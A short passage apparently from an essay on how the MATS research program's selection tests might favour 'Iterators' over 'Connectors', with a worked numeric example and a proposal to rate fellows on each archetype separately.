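Whether this harms the field is conjecture, but an example shows how it could. Suppose 20 strong Iterators and 20 strong future Connectors apply, and the tests identify 80% of the Iterators but only 30% of the Connectors. The program admits 16 Iterators and 6 Connectors. If half of each group go on to do excellent work, the program will have produced eight successful Iterators and three successful Connectors. That looks like a reason to select even more Iterators, although the two groups of applicants were equally good.

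MATS could keep the vocabulary and reduce these risks by rating each fellow separately as a Connector, an Iterator and an Amplifier. These ratings would be better than the shares used in archetypal analysis, which must add up to 100%. Turner might come out as half Connector and half Iterator, but so might someone who was mediocre at both.
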